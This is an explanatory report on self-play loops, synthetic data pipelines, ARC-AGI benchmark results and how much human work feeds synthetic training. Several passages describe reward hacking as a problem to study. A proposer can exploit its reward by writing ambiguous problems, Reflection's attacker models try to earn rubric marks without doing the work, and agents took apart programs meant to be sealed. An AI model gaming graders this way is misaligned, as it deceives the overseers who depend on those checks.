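Their experiments estimated the epiplexity of data from Absolute Zero's three types of programming problem. Stronger proposers wrote problems with more learnable structure, and induction problems contained much more of it than the other two types. As the solver got larger, the measured structure first increased and then decreased. The researchers attribute the decrease to large models memorising the data instead of learning its patterns. In the second experiment, epiplexity fluctuated sharply over repeated rounds of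 self-play instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the problems became more alike.

These results support the claim that unaided self-play does not reliably produce richer data. They don't establish the three conditions, because Liu and colleagues did not train a system that met all three and compare it with systems that lacked one. The second condition can't be necessary in general, because AlphaZero kept improving with a network of fixed size, although a board game is a much narrower setting than the one Liu and colleagues have in mind.

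### Why the loops stall

One explanation is that the problems become trivial or repetitive. Liu and colleagues report that Absolute Zero's proposer tended to write programs that just return their input. R-Zero penalizes similar wording only within a batch, so the same question can reappear in different words or in a later batch.

Mishra's remedy, called Prism, sorts problems by meaning and remembers which topics the proposer has already covered. It divides mathematics into 128 regions, keeps a running count $n_c$ of the problems in each, and multiplies the reward for a suitably difficult problem by

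$$1 + 5\exp(-n_c/\bar{n}),$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average count. A problem in a region the proposer has never visited earns about twice as much as an equally difficult one in a region with an average count. Prism beat five other self-training methods on six of seven mathematics tests, including a lead over R-Zero of about four points on two of them. This suggests that repetition does hold the loops back. But Mishra drew the map of 128 regions from about 12,500 problems in the MATH training set, so Prism keeps its variety partly by following a human syllabus.

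A second explanation is that the proposer learns to exploit its reward. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the plateau in long theorem-proving runs to this, according to Wang and colleagues' summary. A proof checker can guarantee that every accepted proof is valid, but not that the theorem was worth proving.

R-Zero's reward would be easy to exploit in a similar way. Suppose the proposer writes a problem about the probability that "one ball is red" when two balls are drawn from a bag of three red and five blue. The answer is 15/28 if this means exactly one and 9/14 if it means at least one. If the solver's answers split evenly between the two, the proposer gets the maximum reward, even though the problem is badly worded rather than difficult. The solver is then trained to give whichever answer happened to win the majority vote.

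The third explanation is that some majority answers are wrong. Another self-training method raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's score from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, after which the score stalled or fell. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that errors in the model's own labels had accumulated. That is plausible, but repetitive problems could produce the same curve.

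Wrong labels are probably not the only cause of decline. According to their appendix, Wang and colleagues' bare loop marked answers against true ones, yet its performance declined more than that of any method that used voting. This evidence is only suggestive, because it is unclear where the true answers to self-written problems would have come from. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes a better example from work by Jianzhe Lin. A model trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks improved and then collapsed, sometimes to almost no correct answers, even though an automatic check marked every program.

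These explanations are compatible, and different loops may stall for different reasons. The most useful experiment would repair the labels, the variety of problems and the proposer's reward separately in the same loop. For now, the evidence is strongest for a loss of variety, because it occurs even when the labels are supposed to be correct and because countering it directly helps.

### Outside documents

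SPICE, a 2025 system by Bo Liu, Chuanyang Jin and others, gives the proposer documents from a large collection and has it write questions about them. The solver doesn't see the documents, so the proposer can write questions that the solver finds difficult without reasoning better than the solver. The documents also make the questions more varied and, as Liu and colleagues note, reduce the risk that the model invents facts.

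SPICE therefore combines self-play with the rewriting methods used in pretraining. Liu and colleagues object that a fixed collection of text still limits SPICE, because it draws on whatever the collection contains instead of looking for what the solver needs next. This limit may matter little in the short term if the collection is as large as the web. It matters more to anyone who hopes self-play will remove the need for human text, since SPICE depends on that text for its questions.

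### Practising without an exact check

Most self-play research concerns mathematics and programming, but two 2026 systems, G-Zero and J-Zero, try to extend it to writing, advice and conversation.

G-Zero uses hints instead of marks. The proposer writes a request $q$ together with a hint $h$, and the solver first answers without the hint. The proposer's reward depends on how much less probable that answer $a$, which is $T$ tokens long, becomes once the solver has the hint:

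$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\right].$$

A large $\delta$ means the hint would have changed the answer a lot. The solver then answers again with the hint and is trained to prefer the second answer to the first when it has no hint. Huang and colleagues discard the half of the examples with the largest $\delta$, partly because those hints may give the answer away.

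A misleading hint also changes the answer, which is a weakness of the method. The researchers prove that the method works in a simplified setting, but their proof depends on the hinted answers usually being better. In practice the gains were small. After two rounds, the average over seven scores rose from 34.0% to 35.4% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8% to 43.9% for the Llama model. Qwen's score on AIME 2025 rose from 7.2% to 12.4%. Over 70% of its training examples were advice, writing and other open-ended requests, but nearly a tenth were mathematics, so this gain is not clear evidence of transfer from other domains. People also influenced the mixture through the proposer's instructions, which listed the kinds of request to write and limited mathematics and logic to about one in six.

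J-Zero trains a judge model alongside the proposer and the solver. The judge scores the solver's answers, and the proposer tries to write tasks that lower those scores while the solver tries to raise them. To avoid training the judge on its own judgments, Chu and colleagues give it pairs of answers where they assume in advance that one is better. They expect the solver's answer to be better than the proposer's, since only the solver has been trained to answer tasks. They also expect an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of the task to be better than one the solver writes in a single attempt.

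They checked these assumptions with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Claude rated the solver's answer above the proposer's 88% of the time at first and about 66% later, as the tasks got harder. The assembled answers won only 21% of the time in the first round. They first won a majority in the fourth round, and after that won as often as 70% to 80% of the time. Many of the judge's early lessons were therefore wrong, yet the system still improved.

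With the 4-billion-parameter model, J-Zero kept improving for all ten rounds. Its average score rose by 9.5 points on tasks with checkable answers and by 11.2 points on open-ended ones, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked at round 2. This is the best evidence that a loop can avoid an early plateau and that it doesn't need exact checks. However, the open-ended tests are graded by models, which may favor some of the same kinds of answers as the judge.

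The judge also started as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, which other researchers had trained on preferences curated by people and AI. When Chu and colleagues kept this judge fixed, the system still achieved about four-fifths of the total gain on checkable tasks and three-fifths on open-ended ones. Training the judge mattered mainly after round 3, when the version with a fixed judge levelled off. Much of what J-Zero learned "from zero data" was probably already in the judge, so its success is only weak evidence against Reading 3, the view that improvement lasts only while people supply seeds, checks and goals.

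### From small models to frontier models

Nearly all of these results come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Chu and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test larger ones and also left out models already trained to reason at length. Ten rounds of J-Zero gave the solver 150 training steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

A larger model might do better because its majority votes should be right more often, it has more latent ability for practice to bring out, and it can write and check harder problems. Its developers can also add new human problems or better checks whenever progress slows, whereas the small experiments deliberately exclude most outside help.

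Repetition may persist in larger models, though. Yu and colleagues asked several large models to invent 1,000 requests each without any examples, then estimated how many distinct kinds of request each set contained. The estimate was 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4, 11.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and lower for Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2. A reference set of only 175 instructions scored 20.0, and a proposer that drew on that whole set scored 29.1. The experiment didn't include self-play training, and a method like Prism might have produced more variety. But the results suggest that a much more capable model doesn't automatically explore a wide range of problems.

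Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders know only what frontier laboratories choose to publish about their work. A laboratory might not announce that it had overcome the plateau, and would have little reason to report that it had failed. The small-model results are therefore good evidence that current self-play recipes are unstable, but weak evidence of a limit on what larger systems could learn through self-play.

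## ARC puzzles as a test of generality

Self-play research mostly measures progress in mathematics and programming, which already appear often in models' pretraining data. François Chollet designed the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to avoid this problem. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the solver sees only a few examples of it, so a high score should require learning something new. Sceptics say synthetic data can't provide this ability. The best AI systems now solve nearly all the puzzles in the first two editions, but people disagree about how much of this success comes from training on similar puzzles.

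### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. AlphaZero, for example, needed 44 million games to reach its strength at chess. A player who got as good after a thousand games would have learned far more from each one.

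He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure is

$$\text{intelligence} \sim \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right].$$

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond that experience. If two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, the one that needed twice as much prior knowledge and experience scores half as high.

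Nobody can calculate this for a large language model, whose experience includes trillions of tokens of text. Chollet avoided the problem by making puzzles that need only knowledge close to what people are born with, such as a sense of objects and numbers. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a puzzle uses grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours and typically gives two to six demonstrations of its rule.

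In an invented example, three input grids show coloured shapes floating above an empty bottom row. In the matching output grids, the largest shape has fallen to the bottom and the others haven't moved. The solver gets a fourth input, with different shapes and colours, and has to produce the whole output grid correctly. Most people would soon see that only the largest shape falls.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that this approach may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The objection is stronger if developers can produce as many practice puzzles as they like.

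### How developers make synthetic puzzles

Language models have trouble writing complex grids without mistakes. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024) describes an early four-step workaround in which the model writes programs that draw the grids.

1. People write seed programs, which generate random input grids and apply a rule to them.
2. A language model recombines the seeds. Given one program that makes shapes fall and another that recolours the largest shape, it might write a third in which only the largest shape falls.
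3. A computer runs the new program several times. Each run produces an input grid and its output, and a few of these pairs make a puzzle.
4. Filters remove failures, such as programs that crash.

The program uses the rule to produce the grids, and the student has to work out the rule from the grids. Lample and Charton similarly taught a network integration by differentiating random functions. Running the program guarantees that the outputs follow its rule, but the puzzle can still be flawed. If an input grid contained two equally large shapes, for example, the student couldn't know which should fall.

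Recombination also produces new rules, whereas RE-ARC, an earlier collection of hand-written generators, makes unlimited examples of the rules in the original ARC training puzzles. A model trained on them therefore sees only rules that Chollet had already published.

NVARC, NVIDIA's entry in the 2025 ARC Prize contest, used synthetic puzzles on a larger scale. Its code comes with 103,000 synthetic puzzles and 3.2 million augmented ones, which are variants made, for instance, by rotating all of a puzzle's grids or swapping colours. A quarter turn of the invented puzzle above would make the largest shape move sideways, which is a slightly different rule. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the team trained a Qwen3 model with at most 4 billion parameters on 3.26 million augmented samples.

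NVARC also trained its model during the test. In a common version of this method, the system hides one demonstration at a time and practises producing it from the others. Three demonstrations give three exercises, and the eight combinations of rotation and reflection turn those into 24. Swapping colours produces many more. The model trains on all of these exercises before it attempts the real question.

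These exercises are synthetic data that the system makes for itself to practise a rule nobody prepared it for, so they are closer to the working test of generality than the 103,000 puzzles are. AlphaProof similarly practised on variants of a hard problem before returning to the original. But people chose the rotations and colour swaps because they knew these changes usually leave a sensible puzzle, and that knowledge wouldn't help the system practise for an unfamiliar task in law or biology.

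*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that NVARC won with 24.03% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the harder second edition. The runner-up scored 16.53%. NVIDIA credits synthetic data, training during the test and careful engineering, but the contest results don't separate their effects. Even with 3.26 million practice samples, a model of this size failed about three-quarters of the puzzles.

But the winner's press release for the next contest, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% in 2026 and that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. The system used open-source AI and ran without internet access. The contestants may have improved their methods for this kind of puzzle, but they also had better general models to build on than a year earlier.

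### Scores on three editions

Nobody had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-1 under the contest's rules by late 2024, five years after its release. The second edition, ARC-AGI-2, remained difficult for AI systems for a much shorter time. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% in September 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan their moves. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games in March, says people can solve all of them. The best AI model at launch scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, but a revised version of the paper in April raised that figure to 0.50%.

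The scoring penalises wasted moves heavily. If a skilled first-time player finishes a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model earns

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Halving the number of actions can quadruple the score, so a steep rise may exaggerate how much a model has improved. But inefficiency alone does not explain the launch scores. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, planned to stop models at five times the human number of actions, and finishing a level at that limit still earns 4%. Models that averaged below 1% must therefore have rarely got past the early levels, which carry less weight.

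Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

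The table combines those results with ARC Prize's *Results* and the later Standard scores reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The last column gives the highest score ARC Prize lists for each model, which is far above the Standard score for the four newest models.

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, highest listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 92.5% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
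| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 90.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard harness is better for comparing models, but the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions of a human player, who can remember earlier reasoning without writing it down. The headline comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the scores on the same harness are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

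With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. This count covers only Astra's experience within the game, whereas efficiency in Chollet's definition also depends on what the system learned beforehand. If OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar games, the same low action count would be much weaker evidence of intelligence.

### What developers disclose about practice

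The 2025 contest winners published their code, so outsiders can count NVARC's puzzles. The leading laboratories publish much less. In December 2024, OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had used 75% of the public training puzzles to train the version of o3 tested on ARC-AGI-1. Training on these puzzles is legitimate, but it makes the score harder to interpret. No laboratory appears to have given a comparable account for the 2026 models, or said how many synthetic ARC-like tasks it used.

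ARC Prize's rules mainly restrict the harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. An experiment with Duke University shows why this restriction matters. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

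Targeted training could have a similar effect by putting knowledge of the format into the model's parameters, and a rule about harnesses wouldn't prevent this. Keeping the test puzzles private prevents a model from memorising their answers, but a developer can still generate thousands of puzzles like them. *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges part of this problem. It says that frontier models' scores depend on how well their training covers the relevant knowledge, and that this creates new forms of contamination.

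The most informative case so far is Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, nearly four times the previous record. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize attributed the result to stronger logical reasoning, while Anthropic gave no explanation. Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public, so it could have trained the model for that format, though nobody has shown that it did.

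Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over the previous model, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on data specific to the genre. The pattern does fit that explanation, but two games are a small sample, and results on Witness can't show what Anthropic trained on.

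ARC Prize does not treat high scores as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization", but points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

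### Why newer editions fall sooner

Small specialised models provide the clearest evidence that high ARC scores don't require broad ability. Cognizant trained a 75-million-parameter model from scratch on ARC data, without general language pretraining. It solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, with two attempts at each. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip. The model solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2's puzzles, so its skill did not carry over well even to harder puzzles in the same format.

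Larger models also had trouble moving between editions. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.5% of ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's games. If its success on the puzzles had come from a general ability to learn unfamiliar rules, we would expect it to do better on the games. The harness caused some of the difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning between moves and condensing its history raised the score to 38.3%, which is still far below its score on the static puzzles. The title says the scores tripled, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

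Developers needed more than five years to master the first edition but little more than a year for the second. Scores on the third rose from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months on the Standard harness. Sceptics still have to explain why the time shortened, since there would be no obvious reason for it if each edition required a new round of practice and nothing carried over.

One explanation is that developers have become better at preparing for the tests. They now know that customers and journalists watch the scores, they have far more computing power, and they know how to generate puzzles and train on them. ARC-AGI-2 also uses the same kind of grids as ARC-AGI-1, so practice for one is partly practice for the other. Better preparation probably explains some of the acceleration, but this explanation fits ARC-AGI-3 less well, because practising with static grids doesn't directly teach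 a model to explore a game and discover its goal.

The acceleration from the second edition to the third is also less certain than it looks. With the Provider Adapter, Astra had nearly perfect scores within six months. On the Standard harness, Faisal reports a best score of 81.2%, from a model released in November, about seven months after the benchmark. That is fast, but not clearly faster than progress on ARC-AGI-2.

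General improvement in reasoning, memory and planning would explain the pattern more simply, since it would help with every edition. Three competing companies reached at least 97% on the third edition with models that are also much better at other work. But that improvement could have come from synthetic data in mathematics and programming, synthetic games, or a better base model, and the companies haven't published enough to tell these apart.

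Poetiq built software to make existing models better at ARC puzzles. When an observer objected that its solver was specific to ARC, the company replied that the solver was specialised but the system behind it was designed for general use, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Frontier laboratories might say the same of their training methods. If so, the shortening times show that a laboratory, including its staff, has become good at producing systems for new tests, but not that a finished model could handle a new test without that help.

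### A test that preparation can't explain

The simplest way to separate the two explanations is to test models that developers finished before the test's format became public. The launch of ARC-AGI-3 came close to this, although ARC Prize had shown a preview in the summer of 2025. The models available at launch did very badly. Later models have done better, but their developers have also had time to prepare.

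ARC Prize plans to release a fourth edition in early 2027, according to Faisal. It will focus on inventing new ideas, so a low first-day score could mean either that the models depended on practice or that invention is harder for them. Scores would be easier to interpret on new games that people find about as hard as ARC-AGI-3 but that have an unfamiliar format. If GPT-6 Astra did nearly as well on those games as on ARC-AGI-3, targeted practice could not explain much of its score. If it dropped to a few percent, and a successor recovered within months of the format becoming public, that would be strong evidence for the sceptics.

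*PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model that infers an ARC rule can reuse it in closely related tasks. This can detect a model that produces the right grid without grasping the rule. The method is less useful for finding out where the ability came from, because a model could learn to grasp every rule by practising on millions of similar ones.

A laboratory could test directly whether synthetic games teach general ability by training two copies of the same model with equal computation, one on synthetic ARC-like games and the other on different material, then testing both on ARC-AGI-3 and on tasks unrelated to games. If only the copy trained on games did well on ARC-AGI-3, and it did no better on the unrelated tasks, the games would have taught a narrow skill. If the other copy did about as well on ARC-AGI-3, the score would reflect ability that came from elsewhere in training. An improvement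 on the unrelated tasks in the copy trained on games would most challenge sceptics.

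## What people contribute to synthetic data pipelines

A laboratory that quickly produces models for each new test relies on its staff as well as its models. According to Reading 3, improvement would stop if people stopped contributing. No laboratory has tested this at full scale, but some now describe their pipelines in enough detail to show what people do and what models do.

Much of the newest synthetic data is for agents, models that work through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. They train in RL environments, each with a task, a starting state, a set of tools and an automatic grader.

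### One pipeline, stage by stage

The AI company Reflection gives an unusually full account of what people contribute in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It gathered several million tasks from open-source collections, outside vendors and its own generators, and kept nearly a million. The office-work tasks are the most instructive, because no test suite can measure how good a business report is.

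The seeds are real professional documents from the web. Reflection pairs each one with an occupation from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of jobs. The people who wrote the documents unknowingly supplied most of the subject matter.

A model then writes an instruction in the voice of a manager. It also prepares two to five reference files (including the original document), a finished example of the work, and a rubric for grading it. For command-line tasks, Reflection added settings for tone and level of detail, which helped keep the instructions from all sounding alike.

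Each office task comes with the software needed to complete it. A separate set of tasks, which trains the model to use tools more generally, came from an open-source collection and from vendors who had modelled company workflows in fields such as finance and law. Across these tasks there are 1,107 different tools, with about 62 available in an average task.

The rubric divides the work into small, weighted criteria. A judge model opens the submitted files, checks the calculations and scores each criterion. Submissions that score above a threshold get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Reflection chose the threshold by experiment.

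Filtering takes the most effort. A draft task has to pass eight automatic checks and nine judgements by a model, and the model that wrote it gets up to ten rounds to fix faults. The model that writes the tasks and the one that judges them belong to the same family, so Reflection then has models from a different family vote on the tasks that pass. The vote kept only about 42% of them. Either the first judge had missed many faults or the second group was too strict, and another vote among models wouldn't settle which.

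Other models attack the remaining tasks. One type of attacker sees the rubric and tries to earn marks without doing the work. Two judges then examine the same files. One checks whether the files satisfy the rubric, and the other checks whether they achieve the task's purpose. If the judges disagree, the task may have a loophole.

People mostly review the automatic checks on synthetic data. For the command-line tasks, expert annotators measured how well these checks did what Reflection intended, and staff rewrote them when they found new kinds of fault. For example, some generated tasks gave the agent a program that was supposed to be sealed, but the agent could take it apart.

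Reflection changed the mixture of tasks five times during training. The model practised only mathematics, science and competitive programming from 26% to 52% of the way through, then only software engineering until 65%. It had no web-search tasks until the 83% mark. Yet its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between the 27% and 83% marks. This is some evidence against Reading 2, the view that gains don't spread to other domains. It isn't conclusive, because Reflection had fine-tuned the model before this training on examples from all its training domains, including web search.

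The main run lasted four weeks and produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Reflection reports no sign of a plateau, so the run probably ended more because of time and money than because the data ran out.

### The market for expertise

Reflection bought some of its tasks from vendors, and it describes their work as good and difficult but expensive. Laboratories have long paid people to label data and write example answers, and Scale AI built a large business on that work. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for just under half of the company. Demand has since moved towards specialists. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI's Project Mercury was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models.

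Other firms sell whole environments. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Mechanize, a start-up that builds them, was offering software engineers salaries of $500,000. It also cited a report in *The Information* that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The figures are about a year old, and the discussions may not have led to purchases. But laboratories would be unlikely to consider spending this much if their models could already produce equally good environments on their own.

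Prices like these are also a strong reason to automate. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi puts the cost of reinforcement learning for its larger model at $2.6 million. At $150 an hour, that would buy about 17,000 hours of a former banker's time. A million tasks that each took an expert an hour to write would cost $150 million at the same rate, almost 60 times Xiaomi's figure. Reflection found that its own generators could provide the quality, difficulty and volume it needed, but it still bought from vendors.

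### How good a verifier has to be

These pipelines mix so many human and machine contributions that their results can't show which ones mattered. Smaller experiments can change one contribution at a time.

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of selecting data. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix, a standard problem in linear algebra. The model could produce good answers much more often than it could identify them. Its first answer was within 1% of the correct values for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but the one it rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%.

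A verifier can do the recognising, and it doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a generator sorts items into two classes and gets a share $p$ of them wrong. The verifier keeps a share $\phi$ of the correct labels and a share $\psi$ of the wrong ones. The correct labels outnumber the wrong ones in the data it keeps if $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, which is the same as

$$p < p^\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}.$$

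Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a simple student classifier becomes perfectly accurate below this threshold and gets every answer wrong above it.

For example, if a generator is wrong 70% of the time and a verifier keeps 90% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones, then out of 100 labels the verifier keeps 27 correct and 21 wrong, and the student learns the right rule. If the verifier kept half of the wrong labels instead, the 35 wrong labels would outnumber the 27 correct ones, and the student would learn the wrong rule.

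The threshold is less abrupt in real tasks. In the eigenvalue experiment, a student trained on 10 million unselected answers did worse than its generator, while perfect selection nearly doubled the accuracy. The student began to beat the generator at a $p^\star$ of about 0.65, so the verifier could keep every correct answer and about 54% of the wrong ones and still be useful. Feng and colleagues say this agrees with the generator's error rate, but their table puts that rate at about 80%. The verifier therefore seems to have been more useful than the theory predicts. One possible reason is that wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, whereas each example in a two-class problem has only one possible wrong label.

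Their other experiment shows how human work can enter a pipeline through selection alone. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They kept the eighth of its summaries that most resembled the professional ones. A model trained on the selected summaries scored higher than one trained on all 307,000 professional summaries.

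The professional summaries determined which machine summaries the student saw, so the apparent success of synthetic data depended partly on human work. The test also favored the method, because the researchers selected and scored summaries by the same measure, word overlap with the professional version.

A more capable model is not necessarily a better selector. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but using it to select from Llama-2's summaries worked about as well as selecting at random. Llama-2 did better when it selected from its own summaries, and a model trained on those selections even outperformed the original generator. Feng and colleagues attribute this partly to the summaries covering new articles that the model had not trained on. A laboratory that replaces its human judges with its best model can't assume that selection will improve.

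### Where the verifier's knowledge runs out

Repeated selection has a different long-term effect. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed a student that trains, round after round, only on those of its own outputs that a verifier accepts. In their mathematical model, the student is trying to estimate a true value $\theta^\star$. The verifier has its own idea of the value, $\theta_c$, and accepts data that roughly agree with it. If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the student ends up at $\theta_c$, whether or not that is the truth. Leaving out sampling noise, its distance from the verifier's idea shrinks each round by at least a constant factor $\rho < 1$:

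$$\lVert\theta_k - \theta_c\rVert \le \rho^k\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_c\rVert.$$

Suppose the true value is 10, the student's estimate starts at 8, the verifier's estimate is 10.5, and the gap between the two shrinks by a fifth each round. After seven rounds the student's estimate is about 9.98. Further rounds move it past the true value towards 10.5. The final error of 0.5 is smaller than the original error of 2, but stopping at round seven would have been better, and only someone with independent evidence about the true value would know to stop there. A stricter verifier moves the student's estimate to 10.5 faster but doesn't change the final value.

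Yi and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images and used a verifier trained on about 60,000. In each round, the verifier kept the most realistic tenth of the generator's images of each digit, and the generator trained on those. Image quality improved quickly for about 15 rounds and levelled off by round 40. On a standard error measure, the generator reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, the images deteriorated badly. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the gains stopped earlier and sometimes reversed.

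The generator trained on its own images of handwritten digits, but it improved because the verifier had been trained on 120 times as many real ones. The verifier passed on some of what it had learned just by choosing which images the generator trained on. People had written and collected the real digits, so this is a clear case of human information reaching a model through synthetic data.

The limit applies mainly to verifiers that learned their standards from data, such as the judge models that score answers against rubrics. A proof checker uses the correct standard for a valid proof, so training against it doesn't steer a model toward false answers. This is one reason to expect Reading 3 to fail first in mathematics.

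### Replacing the human examples

An older experiment removed human examples instead of human judgement. In *A Little Human Data Goes a Long Way* (2024), Dhananjay Ashok and Jonathan May gradually replaced the human-made training examples in eight fact-checking and question-answering data sets with synthetic ones. Performance fell only slightly until they had replaced 90%, then dropped sharply as they replaced the rest. Adding as few as 125 human examples to a fully synthetic set reliably improved performance.

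Generators have improved a great deal since 2024, so the threshold may now be higher than 90%. It is also unclear what the last human examples contributed. People also wrote the test questions, probably with the same habits of phrasing and the same idea of a good question. The hundred or so real examples may therefore have taught the model what the test was like and what people wanted from it, rather than anything about the subject.

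### Supplying information

People do at least three jobs in these pipelines: they supply information, judge quality and choose goals. Models have taken over more of the work of supplying information than of choosing goals.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives counts for several kinds of agent task, which show how much of each the company took from existing sources.

| Type of agent | Tasks | Environment | Task prompts |
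|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24,667 | Real | Taken from existing sources |
| Search | 50,275 | Real | Written by models |
| General | 4,417 | Built by models | Written by models |

For the code tasks, DeepSeek searched millions of software problems that people had reported and fixed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For the general tasks, an agent built 1,827 environments and wrote the problems, the solutions and the programs that check them. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team combined both approaches by collecting real fixes from GitHub and planting new bugs in working code.

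Fully automated pipelines can now build environments in bulk. *SynthTools* (2025) presents a pipeline in which language models do every step. The pipeline produced 6,800 environments with 73,883 tools and 79,925 tasks. *Agent World Model* (2026) offers 1,000 environments for activities such as shopping and travel, on the grounds that human-made ones are hard to scale and often lack variety. Reflection also used a model to design graduate mathematics courses in 38 areas, which yielded several thousand concepts to combine into new problems.

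Like the "zero data" self-play systems, these pipelines still draw on the human text their models learned from. *Agent-World* (2026) argues for also collecting real data directly from the web, which already holds plenty of up-to-date, structured information. Its pipeline sends agents to gather this data.

Several companies also want information that isn't on the web. Xiaomi's employees contributed programming requests as seeds, and agents turned them into tasks with tests. DeepSeek collects examples of its models' failures from employees and feeds them into the generator described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a model for engineering, describes environments built from semiconductor work scenarios that experts had reviewed. These companies could have had a model invent the scenarios, so they presumably think real ones contain something a model would miss,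 such as a team's odd way of naming its files.

### Judging quality

Models now do nearly all the marking, and they write many of the marking schemes. In *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), a model writes each task with a checking program, a rubric and a hint. Other models then attempt the task six times, three times with the hint, and the results help decide whether to accept or revise it. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) also describes invented tasks, simulated environments and rubric-based rewards. In Xiaomi's office tasks, an earlier version of the model being trained marks the open-ended parts.

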